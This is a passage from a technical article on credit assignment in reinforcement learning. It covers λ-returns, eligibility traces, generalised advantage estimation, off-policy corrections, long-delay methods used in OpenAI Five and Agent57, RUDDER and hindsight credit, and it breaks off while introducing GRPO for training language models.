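The trace-decay parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and the factor 1−λ makes the weights add up to 1. With λ = 0.8, the one-step return has a weight of 0.2, the two-step return 0.16 and the three-step return 0.128. Every n-step return that reaches the end of the run equals the full return, which therefore gets all the remaining weight. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target and λ = 1 gives the full return.

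With guesses of 5 for low mileage and 4 for high mileage, the n-step returns from the first of the four periods before the bus is sold are 5.5, 5.14, 5.14 and 2.224. At λ = 0.8 their weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.512, so the λ-return is 3.72 and the first guess of 5 is 1.28 too high.

### The eligibility trace

A learner can't compute the λ-return until the run is over. The algorithm TD(λ), which Sutton published in 1988, makes the same correction in small parts as the run goes on. It keeps a trace E(s) for every state, starting at zero. At each step it multiplies all traces by γλ, adds 1 to the trace of the present state, and then uses the TD error δ to update every state at once:

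V(s) ← V(s) + αδE(s)

When the agent leaves the corridor, the last cell has a trace of 1 and a cell k steps earlier has a trace of (γλ)ᵏ, which is 0.72ᵏ when γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.8. The first reward changes each cell's estimate by α times the share below.

| Steps before the last cell | λ = 0 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 9 (the entrance) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

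At λ = 0.8, the entrance reaches half its true value after 24 runs.

These shares depend only on how recently the agent visited each state. In the example from Pignatelli and colleagues, the first move alone decides the outcome, but a trace gives that move the smallest share.

The trace and the λ-return lead to the same total update, provided the estimates stay fixed during the run. To see why, add the first two TD errors from a state s₀, discounting the second:

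δ₀ + γδ₁ = r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀) + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)

The two V(s₁) terms cancel, leaving the two-step return minus V(s₀). Similarly, the first n errors add up to the n-step return minus V(s₀).

The λ-return averages these sums. The error δᵢ appears in every sum with n greater than i, and the weights of those sums add up to (1−λ)(λⁱ + λⁱ⁺¹ + …) = λⁱ. Therefore

G^λ − V(s₀) = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

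In the bus example the four errors are 0.5, −0.4, 0 and −4. Multiplied by powers of 0.72, they add up to 0.5 − 0.288 + 0 − 1.493 = −1.28, the same correction as before.

The last step is to change the order of summation. The λ-return adds up all later errors for each state (the forward view), while the trace distributes each error over all earlier states (the backward view). Both count every pair of a state and a later error once, weighted by γλ to the power of the distance between them. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) gives the derivation for λ = 1 in four lines.

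### Repeated visits and changing estimates

In the corridor, the two views agree exactly even if the learner updates during the run, because the agent visits each cell only once. If the agent revisits states, an early update changes the later TD errors, so the views agree only approximately, and only when α is small.

A state's trace also grows with repeated visits. The bus has low mileage in the first, second and fourth periods, so with γλ = 0.72 the trace of the low-mileage state is 1.89 at the sale. With α = 0.1, the final error of −4 lowers that state's estimate by 0.76. A common variant, the replacing trace, resets the trace to 1 at each visit instead of adding 1. The same error then lowers the estimate by 0.4. According to van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues (2015), in *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning*, the accumulating trace can easily make estimates diverge when both α and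 λ are large, even on simple tasks.

True online TD(λ) removes the approximation in ordinary TD(λ). It produces exactly the same estimates as an ideal but slow learner that goes back to the beginning of the run at every step and redoes all its updates with the data available so far. This takes two small changes to the ordinary update rule and little extra computation. The algorithm works for tables and for linear function approximation, where the value is a weighted sum of features of the state. In tests on random problems, signals from a prosthetic arm and an Atari game, it often learned faster than the older versions and never more slowly.

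Traces are harder to use with neural networks. The trace has one entry per network parameter and stores gradients, which show how to change the parameters to raise each past estimate. By the time an error arrives, the parameters have changed, so the stored gradients are out of date. In the grid experiments of *Preferential Temporal Difference Learning* (2021), every algorithm predicted worse with traces than with the corresponding forward-view updates. Programs that use neural networks therefore usually store a batch of steps and compute multi-step returns directly from it.

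### Bias and variance on a random walk

Nothing in the corridor happens by chance, so full returns have no disadvantage there. A standard test with randomness is a random walk over 19 states in a row. Each run starts in the middle, and every step goes left or right with equal probability. The reward is 1 for leaving on the right and −1 for leaving on the left, with no discounting (γ = 1). The true state values rise evenly from −0.9 to 0.9 from left to right, and a run takes 100 steps on average.

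The middle state has a true value of 0, but its full return is either 1 or −1, so the return has a standard deviation of 1. If the value estimates for the other states are correct, a one-step target has a standard deviation of only 0.1 and a four-step target 0.2. But the estimates are wrong at the start. When they are all zero, the one-step target is also zero except in the states next to the two exits, so it is zero even in a state whose true value is 0.8.

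The test measures the root-mean-square error over all 19 states, averaged over the first ten runs and 100 repetitions. Estimating zero for every state gives an error of 0.55. The best n-step learner, with n = 4 and α around 0.4, has an average error a little under 0.3. One-step learning does worse, and returns of hundreds of steps do worse still, with errors above 0.4. Learning with λ-returns shows the same pattern, and its best result, at an intermediate λ, is slightly better than the best n-step result.

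An intermediate λ also works best on small control problems such as balancing a pole, and performance drops sharply as λ gets close to 1. There is no good theory for choosing λ in advance. Traces help most when experience is scarce, because they let the agent learn more from each run. If a fast simulator can supply unlimited runs, simple one-step updates may make better use of computing time.

### Generalised advantage estimation

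Policy gradient methods need the advantage of each action, and TD errors can supply it. If V is exact, the TD error after an action equals that action's advantage on average. If V is inaccurate, it helps to include more rewards. The discounted sum of k TD errors is the k-step return minus V(s₀), and in that sum the estimate at the far end has a weight of only γᵏ. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average these k-step estimates with the weights of the λ-return. By the same algebra as before, the result is

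Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

This is generalised advantage estimation (GAE). For the manager's first decision to keep the engine, the advantage estimates are 0.5 at λ = 0, −1.28 at λ = 0.8 and −2.78 at λ = 1. The sign changes near λ = 0.48, so this run makes keeping the engine more likely below that point and less likely above it. These differences would average out over many runs if the value estimates were exact, but they may persist if the value estimates are wrong, so λ can affect which policy the agent ends up with.

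In this method γ and λ both reduce noise, but they introduce bias under different conditions. Schulman and colleagues take the undiscounted total as the real goal, so their γ is what Dewanto and Gallagher call an artificial discount factor. Any γ below 1 then introduces bias even if the value function is perfect, because it removes most of the effect of rewards far beyond the effective horizon. A λ below 1 introduces bias only if the value function is inaccurate. With exact values, every later TD error is zero on average whatever the first action was, so shrinking those errors reduces noise without adding bias.

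This probably explains why Schulman and colleagues found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ. They used GAE to train simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, and to teach the two-legged one to stand up from the ground. The two-legged tasks needed the equivalent of one or two weeks of real-time experience. The same λ is now a setting in language model training.

### Learning about one policy while following another

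All the methods so far are on-policy, meaning that they evaluate the policy the agent follows. Q-learning is off-policy, because the agent explores while it learns the values of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate. Multi-step returns cause a problem here because they include the rewards that follow exploratory actions. Suppose each corridor cell also has a pit that gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, and in each cell the agent steps into the pit 10% of the time through random exploration. The average full return from the entrance is then −0.33, although an agent that always moves right would get 0.39.

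One-step Q-learning avoids this because its target uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. To keep this property with traces, Watkins proposed resetting them to zero whenever the agent takes a non-greedy action. An exploratory step into a pit then has no effect on the estimates of earlier actions, but frequent exploration keeps the traces short. If one action in ten is non-greedy, a trace lasts ten steps only 35% of the time.

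Importance sampling corrects the returns instead of cutting them. It multiplies each return by one ratio, π/μ, for each action in it, where π is the action's probability under the policy the agent is learning about and μ is its probability under the policy the agent follows. The corrected returns are right on average but can be extremely noisy. If the agent goes left or right with equal probability for ten steps while learning about a policy that always goes right, then on average one run in 1,024 gets a weight of 1,024 and the rest get zero.

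*Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning* (Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2016) shows that several methods multiply the trace by γ and a second factor at each action, and differ only in that second factor. The last three columns give the second factor for λ = 1.

| Method | Factor | π = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | π = 1, μ = 0.5 | π = 0, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | π/μ | 1 | 2 | 0 |
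| Q(λ) without cuts | λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tree-backup | λπ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrace | λ min(1, π/μ) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Q(λ) without cuts keeps the trace even after actions that the target policy would never take. Its convergence guarantee for learning an optimal policy requires λ below (1−γ)/(2γ), which is only 0.056 at γ = 0.9. Tree-backup is safe for any pair of policies, but it shortens traces even when the two policies are the same. Retrace, which Munos and colleagues propose, keeps the full trace in that case and never multiplies it by more than 1. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) also finds that Retrace cuts returns less heavily than tree-backup and derives a better convergence factor for it.

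Munos and colleagues proved that if the factor always lies between 0 and π/μ, each round of expected updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates approach the true values of the policy the agent is learning about. At least when the values are stored in a table, the choice of factor within that range affects the speed and noise of learning but not the result. If that policy is fully greedy, Retrace's factor is λ after a greedy action and 0 after any other, which is Watkins's rule. The proof was therefore the first to show that Watkins's method converges, a question open since 1989.

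### Cliff walking

The cliff-walking problem shows what happens when a learner makes no correction for exploration. The agent crosses a grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and the agent takes a random action 10% of the time.

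Sarsa replaces the maximum in Q-learning's target with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. It is named after the state, action, reward, state and action used in its update. In this experiment, the two learners have the same rewards, discount factor and exploration rate.

Q-learning learns the shortest path, which takes 13 steps along the edge of the cliff, while Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. As long as the agents continue to explore, Sarsa receives a total reward of about −25 per run and Q-learning about −50, because a random step sends the Q-learning agent over the edge on roughly a quarter of its attempts.

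Both learners are correct about the policy they evaluate. Q-learning evaluates an agent that always takes its chosen action, and the edge path is best for that agent. Sarsa evaluates the agent as it behaves, including its random steps. Moving one row up adds two steps and avoids about ten chances of falling, each with a probability of ε/4. The detour therefore gives a higher return once ε is above roughly 0.008. If the designer gradually reduces ε to zero, both learners end up on the edge path.

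With Sarsa and a constant ε, exploration therefore affects which policy even a lone agent learns, and not only how fast it learns.

### When λ changes the final behaviour

If an on-policy learner uses a table, follows a fixed policy and fully observes the state, its estimates converge to the same values whatever λ is. When V is correct, every n-step return equals V(s) on average, and so does any weighted mixture of them. Two learners with different λ can still differ after limited experience.

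Function approximation removes this guarantee. Suppose a learner can't tell the ten corridor cells apart and must give them all the same value, w. With full returns, w settles at the average of the true values, 0.65. With one-step TD, nine of the ten steps have a target of 0.9w and so an error of −0.1w, while the last step has a target of 1 and an error of 1 − w. The errors sum to zero at w ≈ 0.53. With λ = 0.8, w settles at 0.59.

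John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 how far off such an estimate can be. With linear function approximation and data from the policy under evaluation, the final mean squared error is at most

(1 − γλ)/(1 − γ)

times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. At γ = 0.9 the limit is 10 times the smallest error for λ = 0, 2.8 times for λ = 0.8, and exactly the smallest error for λ = 1. The actual error may be much lower than this limit. In the corridor with one shared value, one-step TD has about 1.4 times the smallest error. With data from a different policy there is no such guarantee, and bootstrapped estimates can grow without limit.

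A smaller average error doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 0.5 or enter the corridor, which it values at 0.9 times the shared value. The one-step learner values the corridor at 0.47, so it takes the reward. The learner with full returns values it at 0.59 and enters, although entering is worth only 0.35. It overestimates the corridor because the best single value for all ten cells is too high for the entrance.

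Hidden information can make the choice of λ matter even when value estimates are stored in a table. Pendrith and McGarity (1997), in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*, study agents whose observations leave out something about the past that affects later rewards. They treat each observation as a player in a game, choosing the action the agent takes there. A policy is a learning equilibrium under a given learning method if no player would switch to another action once the method's estimates for that policy have settled.

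In one of their examples, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at A and then 0 or 1 at B, where it no longer knows what it chose at A. The only reward comes at the end and depends on both choices:

| | 0 at B | 1 at B |
|---|---|---|
| **0 at A** | 1 | −2 |
| **1 at A** | 0 | 2 |

The best policy is to choose 1 both times. A Monte Carlo learner that follows it gets a return of 2 after choosing 1 at A and −2 after trying 0, so it keeps the policy. One-step Q-learning can't keep this policy even if it starts with it. Both actions at A bring no reward and lead to the same observation B, so they get the same estimate, and the agent starts choosing between them at random. At B, action 0 then earns 0.5 on average and action 1 earns 0, so the agent switches to 0. From then on, its reward fluctuates between 0 and 1.

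This happens at any discount factor. Longer n-step returns don't solve the problem in general, because adding n − 1 steps between A and B brings it back.

Pendrith and McGarity use another example for TD(λ). Runs start at A or B with equal probability. From A the agent can leave with a small reward or go on to C, and from B it always goes to C. Leaving C gives a reward of 1 if the run started at A and 0 if it started at B. With γ = 0.9, going on from A is worth 0.9. But C is worth at most 0.5 on average, so at λ = 0.8 the learner values going on at no more than 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81. If leaving A at once gives 0.85, the agent wrongly leaves. Raising λ narrows the range of rewards for which this happens, but only λ = 1 eliminates the mistake.

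They also prove that if the learner uses full returns, counted from the first visit to each observation, and γ = 1, every optimal policy that relies only on observations is a learning equilibrium. Changing the action at one observation changes the total reward by the probability of reaching that observation times the change in its estimated value. A switch that looked better at one observation would therefore improve the whole policy, which is impossible if the policy is already optimal.

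The proof fails for γ below 1, even with full returns. Suppose the agent reaches an observation D after one step in half of the runs and after two steps in the other half. At D, action 0 gives a reward of 1 after the short route and 1.05 after the long one, while action 1 gives 2 after the short route and 0 after the long one. Action 0 has the higher average reward at D, 1.025 against 1. But when the rewards are discounted to the start with γ = 0.9, action 1 is worth more, 0.9 against 0.875. The estimate at D doesn't account for how long the agent took to get there, just as most policy gradient code leaves out the factor γᵗ.

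The positive result guarantees only that a learner already at an optimal policy will stay there, not that it will find one. In the example with two choices, choosing 0 both times is also an equilibrium for a Monte Carlo learner, since changing either choice alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0 or −2. Memory would also remove the difficulty for one-step Q-learning. If the agent remembered its choice at A, B would become two separate states and the task would become an ordinary Markov decision process. How much a learner remembers matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma too, where traces can carry credit from one round to earlier ones.

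## Games in which the reward comes long after the decisive action

The corridor had only ten cells, whereas a match in the video game Dota 2 has about 20,000 steps, and a mistake in the first few minutes can decide the result half an hour later. Some designers have dealt with such delays by raising the discount factor or letting the agent find a suitable one. Others have changed how the agent assigns credit.

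### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. OpenAI Five, built by OpenAI, controls each hero on its team with a copy of the same neural network. In April 2019 it beat the world champions by two games to none, in a version of the game limited to 17 of its 117 heroes.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) used PPO and generalised advantage estimation to train the agent OpenAI Five. The agent acts every 0.133 seconds, so they express the discount factor γ as a horizon in game time, 0.133/(1−γ) seconds. They raised this horizon from 60 to 840 seconds over ten months of training. They then trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game, and raised its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds.

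| Horizon | γ | Steps | Weight of a win 45 minutes away | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.9978 | 450 | practically 0 | OpenAI Five, lowest |
| 180 s | 0.9993 | 1,350 | 0.0000003 | Rerun, start |
| 360 s | 0.9996 | 2,700 | 0.0006 | Rerun, end |
| 840 s | 0.9998 | 6,300 | 0.04 | OpenAI Five, highest |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 27,000 | 0.47 | test with win or loss only |

In a 2018 post on OpenAI Five, OpenAI reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward's weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. These horizons were unusually long for the time. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second.

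Even so, a win counted for very little at the start of a game. The agents could learn because they also received rewards for progress, such as collecting gold or destroying towers. Heroes become much stronger as a game goes on, so the late game would have produced most of these rewards. To prevent this, the designers cut all rewards by 40% for each ten minutes on the game clock, except the reward for winning or losing. When an agent compares two of the reduced rewards, the cut works like a second discount factor with a horizon of about 20 minutes.

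In a smaller experiment, the agent received a reward only for winning or losing, with a horizon of one hour. It learned to beat a hand-written program consistently but needed far more experience than an agent with the extra rewards.

Berner and colleagues took an agent trained at a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training at several different horizons. Longer horizons led to more wins against the agent's earlier self, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains became smaller. They conclude that the training could assign credit accurately over such long periods. But a longer horizon also brings the training objective closer to winning, so the agent may have improved partly because it had a better goal. The last increase was also unnecessary for reaching this level of play, since Rerun never went beyond 360 seconds and won over 98% of its games against the final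 OpenAI Five.

The trace-decay parameter stayed at 0.95 throughout, so a TD error kept only about a third of its weight after 20 steps, which is less than three seconds of play. Credit for actions taken minutes before the reward therefore had to pass through bootstrapped value estimates.

With five heroes on a team, the learner must also work out which hero earned a reward. OpenAI handled this with a setting called team spirit, τ. If a hero's own reward is ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

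r = (1−τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each of the others 0.06. At τ = 1, each hero receives 0.2. The team's total is the same at every τ.

Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to play for the team, which corresponds to τ = 1. But full sharing also rewards each hero for its teammates' actions, which makes its own contribution harder to detect. They therefore raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In small tests, τ = 0 gave the fastest progress at the beginning, and 0.5 soon overtook it. They expected 1 to be best late in training, but their tests covered only the early part.

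Both γ and τ change what is best for each hero. OpenAI first set them to give the agents an easier objective, then adjusted them to bring that objective closer to the real one.

### Agents that choose their own discount factor

OpenAI's engineers adjusted γ by hand, while *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) used an algorithm to choose it. The paper's agent was the first to beat a human benchmark in all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Earlier agents had failed at a few of them, including two with long delays, Skiing and Solaris. In Skiing, the player goes downhill through a series of gates and gets the whole reward at the end, based on the time taken plus five seconds for each missed gate.

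Agent57 learns 32 policies in one network. Each has its own γ, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and its own weight for a bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The policies with a large bonus have a low γ, because the bonus comes often and quickly. Before each run, a bandit algorithm picks one of the policies, learning by trial which scores best. It averages each policy's scores over the last 160 runs, adds an extra amount for policies it has rarely tried, and picks the one with the highest total. During training, it picks at random half the time instead.

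The bandit algorithm compares undiscounted scores, so γ serves here as a learning setting.

On Skiing, the algorithm quickly settled on a high γ. Agent57 scored −4,203, just above the human score of −4,337. Random play scores −17,098, and the best possible score is −3,272. Agent57 passed the human score in 51 other games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion on Skiing. Badia and colleagues attributed the delay to the noisier returns that come with a high γ. An earlier agent with γ fixed at 0.9999 also beat the human score on Skiing, but that value made its training unstable in other games. In some games, such as Gravitar and Beam Rider, the algorithm started with a low γ and raised it during training, much as OpenAI's engineers had done.

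Solaris needed a different change, which was longer training sequences. Agent57's network has a memory and was originally trained on sequences of 80 steps. Doubling the length to 160 steps improved the score on Solaris more than on any other game in the comparison, and Agent57 reached 44,200. A later agent, in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), needed much less experience. After a billion frames, it scored about 84,000 on Alien, compared with Agent57's 3,100 at the same point.

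Instead of choosing from a list, an agent can adjust γ gradually. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, treat γ and λ as quantities to learn during training. The agent first updates its network parameters from θ to θ′, using a return with the present γ. It then measures the performance J of the updated policy on new experience, using a fixed discount factor γ′. Finally it moves γ in the direction that would have made this performance better:

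γ ← γ + β × (dJ/dθ′) × (dθ′/dγ)

Here β is a small step size. The last factor measures how a slightly different γ would have changed the update, and the factor before it measures how that change would have affected performance. The same rule applies to λ.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a chain of ten steps, with a separate γ for each state. The rewards alternated between a reliable 0.1 and a random value with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method learned a high γ for the states with the reliable reward and a low γ for the noisy ones, which cut off the return where it would mostly have added noise.

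They then tested the method on the 57 Atari games, with a single γ for all states. The table gives the median score after 200 million frames, on a scale where random play is 0% and the human benchmark is 100%. Each game started from a position taken from human play.

| Setting | Median score |
|---|---|
| γ fixed at 0.99 | 144% |
| γ fixed at 0.995 | 212% |
| γ fixed at 0.998 | 209% |
| γ fixed at 0.999 | 115% |
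| γ learned, γ′ = 0.99 | 233% |
| γ learned, γ′ = 0.995 | 268% |
| γ and λ learned, γ′ = 0.995 | 293% |

Raising the fixed γ from 0.99 to 0.995 gave about three quarters of the gain from learning γ with γ′ = 0.99. When the games began with a few idle moves instead, the advantage over the best fixed γ was smaller, 276% against 257%. Learning λ alone made little difference. The designer must still choose γ′, although the results depended less on γ′ than on a fixed γ. The networks also needed the current γ as an input. Without it, their value estimates lagged behind changes in γ, and the median fell to 183%, below the best fixed setting. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) extends the method from γ and λ to the whole update target, which a second network learns.

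### Why key-and-door tasks are hard

In a key-and-door task, a high γ isn't enough, because the agent collects many unrelated rewards between the decisive action and its result. Suppose an agent first chooses whether to pick up a key, and picking it up earns no reward. The agent then spends 100 steps in a second room, where each step has a one-half probability of bringing an apple worth 1, with or without the key. At the end it reaches a door that opens only with the key, and opening it earns a reward of 2.

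The signal is 2γ¹⁰¹, the difference the key makes to the return from the first step, and the noise is the variation in that return caused by the apples. If the agent takes the key in half of its runs, it can compare the average returns with and without the key. The last column shows roughly how many runs the agent needs before the difference between these averages is twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance.

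| γ | Signal | Noise (standard deviation) | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 7 billion |
| 0.95 | 0.011 | 1.5 | 290,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 3.3 | 325 |
| 1 | 2 | 5.0 | 100 |

A low γ removes almost all of the signal but not the noise, because the first apples come soon after the choice. Setting γ = 1 keeps the signal intact, but every apple then adds noise, and the number of runs needed equals the number of steps in the apple room. For example, 10,000 steps in the room would take 10,000 runs.

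Eligibility traces have the same problem. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the trace of the first choice shrinks to 0.0056 by the time the door opens, while that choice still gets almost full credit for the apples at the start of the second room. Raising λ to 1 restores the signal but also all the noise. An accurate value function would solve the problem, since the predicted return would rise as soon as the agent picked up the key, but the agent must first learn that function from the same rewards.

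### Moving the reward back to the decision

One remedy is to change when the agent receives its reward. In *RUDDER* (2018), Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues train a network with a memory to predict the total reward of a run from the steps so far. The new reward for each step is the change in this prediction:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

In the key-and-door example, the expected total is 51 at the start, 52 if the agent takes the key and 50 if it doesn't. The choice therefore brings an immediate reward of 1 or −1. Each step in the apple room brings 0.5 if there is an apple and −0.5 if there isn't, and the door brings 0 because the network has already predicted what will happen there. With these rewards, even a myopic agent would learn to take the key.

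The network has to learn that the key matters from the same runs as any other learner, but it has the advantage of receiving the apples as input as well as the total. Once it has learned that each apple adds 1, it can subtract their contribution from the total, which makes the effect of the key easier to detect.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on artificial tasks with increasing delays. The table shows how many runs each method needed, on average over 100 trials, to learn one of these tasks.

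| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the length of the delay, although individual trials varied widely. Adding RUDDER to PPO improved Atari scores most clearly in games where rewards came late.

If RUDDER's new rewards add up to the original total in every run, the best policy for an undiscounted agent stays the same, and RUDDER affects only how fast the agent learns. With γ below 1, the best policy may change, because earlier rewards count for more.

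*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes later methods that simplify the redistribution. One gives every step in a run an equal share of the return. Another trains the new rewards so that the return can be estimated from the rewards of a random sample of steps.

Value transport uses the agent's own memory to decide where credit belongs. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues proposed it in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018). Their agent stores a record of each step and can look up old records when it has to act. If it strongly recalls step t at a much later step u, the algorithm adds part of the value predicted after u to the reward at t:

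rₜ ← rₜ + αwV(sᵤ₊₁)

Here w is the attention the agent gave to the record of step t, and α is a fixed fraction. At the door, the agent recalls picking up the key. With w = 1, α = 0.9 and a predicted value of 2, the pickup receives an extra reward of 1.8, and the apples in between do not affect this reward. The algorithm ignores memories from within the effective horizon, where ordinary discounting already works.

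Hung and colleagues tested value transport in simulated rooms, including a key-and-door task in which the agent collected apples for 30 seconds before reaching the door. The agent with value transport learned to pick up the key, while agents with the same memory but no value transport did not.

Value transport relies on the agent recalling the right event, but the memories the network attends to need not be of what caused the reward. If the agent recalls an irrelevant earlier action when it reaches the door, that action gets the extra reward instead. Unlike RUDDER, value transport also adds to the total reward of a run, so it can change which policy is best.

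### Hindsight and counterfactual credit

Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and works backwards. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues estimate h(a|s, s′), the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached state s′. They compare it with the policy's ordinary probability π(a|s) and multiply each later reward by the ratio of the two:

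Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of Σ γᵏ × h(a|s, sₖ)/π(a|s) × rₖ₊₁

The sum starts at k = 1, and sₖ is the state k steps after s. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) explains that the immediate reward r(s, a) needs its own estimate because h, applied to the starting state, would give the probability that the action was taken before a return to that state.

In the key-and-door example, suppose the states in the apple room don't show whether the agent has the key. Reaching the room then gives no information about the first choice, so the ratio is 1 for both actions and the apples add equally to both values. An open door shows that the agent must have taken the key. The ratio at the door is 1/0.5 = 2 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it, so the reward there counts only towards taking the key.

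Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the hindsight method with ordinary actor–critic learning on small tasks, averaging over 100 runs with γ = 1. In one task, each state in a chain offers a shortcut to the goal. The hindsight method had a larger advantage when the agent usually took the long way, because it also updates the values of actions the agent did not take.

The hindsight probabilities are fairly simple to learn in principle. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the task as supervised learning, in which a network predicts the action from the present state and a later one. Learning them from limited data is harder, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) addresses how to estimate the ratio reliably enough to use it in a policy gradient.

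A more basic problem arises if the state includes what the agent is carrying, as it must for the task to be a Markov decision process. Every later state then reveals whether the agent took the key, so the method credits the key with the apples too. From a single run in which the agent took the key, the method estimates that taking it is worth about 104 more than leaving it. From a run in which the agent left the key, it estimates that taking it is worth about 100 less. These estimates still average 2, the correct difference, but they are much noisier than a simple comparison of returns.

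In 2023, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA) to avoid this. It measures how much an action changes the probability of a particular reward, instead of the probability of the state in which the reward arrives. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) gives its formula as

w = P(u′|s, a)/P(u′|s) − 1

where u′ is a description of the later outcome, usually the reward itself. Each later reward counts towards the action with weight w. An apple is equally likely with or without the key, so its weight is 0. The reward at the door has probability 1 with the key and 0.5 on average, so its weight is 1 for taking the key and −1 for leaving it. A single run now puts the difference between the two actions at 4 if the agent took the key and 0 if it didn't. The average is again 2, without any noise from the apples.

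Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on tasks designed for long-term credit assignment, including a simplified key-and-door task. The tasks were small enough to calculate the exact policy gradient, so the researchers could measure each method's error directly. COCOA learned better than hindsight credit assignment and common baselines, and its gradient estimates had less bias and noise. However, it depends on a good description of the outcome. If the door also gave a reward of 1, a learner that identified outcomes only by the size of the reward would confuse the door's reward with an apple's.

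*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) removes noise by subtracting a baseline that uses information from the future. In the example, the baseline could be the number of apples in that run plus 1, so the return minus the baseline is exactly 1 with the key and −1 without it. This is safe only if the future information reveals nothing about the action. A baseline that also used the reward at the door would subtract the effect the agent needs to learn.

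### Research since 2025

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* rates earlier methods on five properties. COCOA satisfies one of them, since it gives no credit to actions with no effect. It fails three others, because an action with an effect may get no credit, larger effects don't always get proportionally more, and the credits don't add up to the total return. Not all of these failures are faults in a learning method. Once an agent always takes the key, P(u′|s, a) equals P(u′|s) and COCOA gives the action no credit, although opening the door still depends on it. The advantage of an action that the policy always takes is also zero. Zero credit is correct for improving a policy, though not for explaining why a run succeeded.

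The paper's own method applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to a model of what causes what. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) instead marks a few steps as decisive and gives no credit to the rest. The Shapley method's version for small problems needs only counts of how often events occur, while COCOA needs a learned model. The experiments don't compare the Shapley method directly with COCOA, so they don't show which assigns credit better.

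Zhang (2026) proves in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that if the record of past runs leaves out something that influenced an action, it may be impossible for any method to infer even the sign of that action's credit. In the proof, a hidden coin toss decides which of two actions the agent takes, and the reward is always 1. The second action might have failed whenever the coin chose the first, which would make the first better on average, but the record is equally consistent with the reverse.

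Zhang also shows that an experiment can give an unbiased measure of an action's effect on the reward. The designer restores the exact state before the decision, plays on from there with each action, and takes the average difference in reward. A game simulator can usually save and reload its state, so this is possible in the key-and-door game, though every decision needs extra runs. It is harder for a language model that works with outside tools, because copying the conversation doesn't restore the state of those tools.

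## Language models trained to reason and use tools

A language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. As in Skiing, the whole reward usually comes at the end. For a maths problem, the reward may be 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise.

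According to Zhang, a response to an easy maths problem takes about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students. Models that use tools work in turns. In each turn the model writes some text and a command, such as a web search, and then receives the result. In one setup for repairing software, an attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

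Since every response ends, nearly all designers set γ = 1, which makes the return from every token equal to the final reward. With γ = 0.999, the return from the first token of a 23,000-token response would include only about one ten-billionth of the reward for a correct answer.

### The same credit for every token

The most common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek published in 2024. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response gets the advantage

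Â = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

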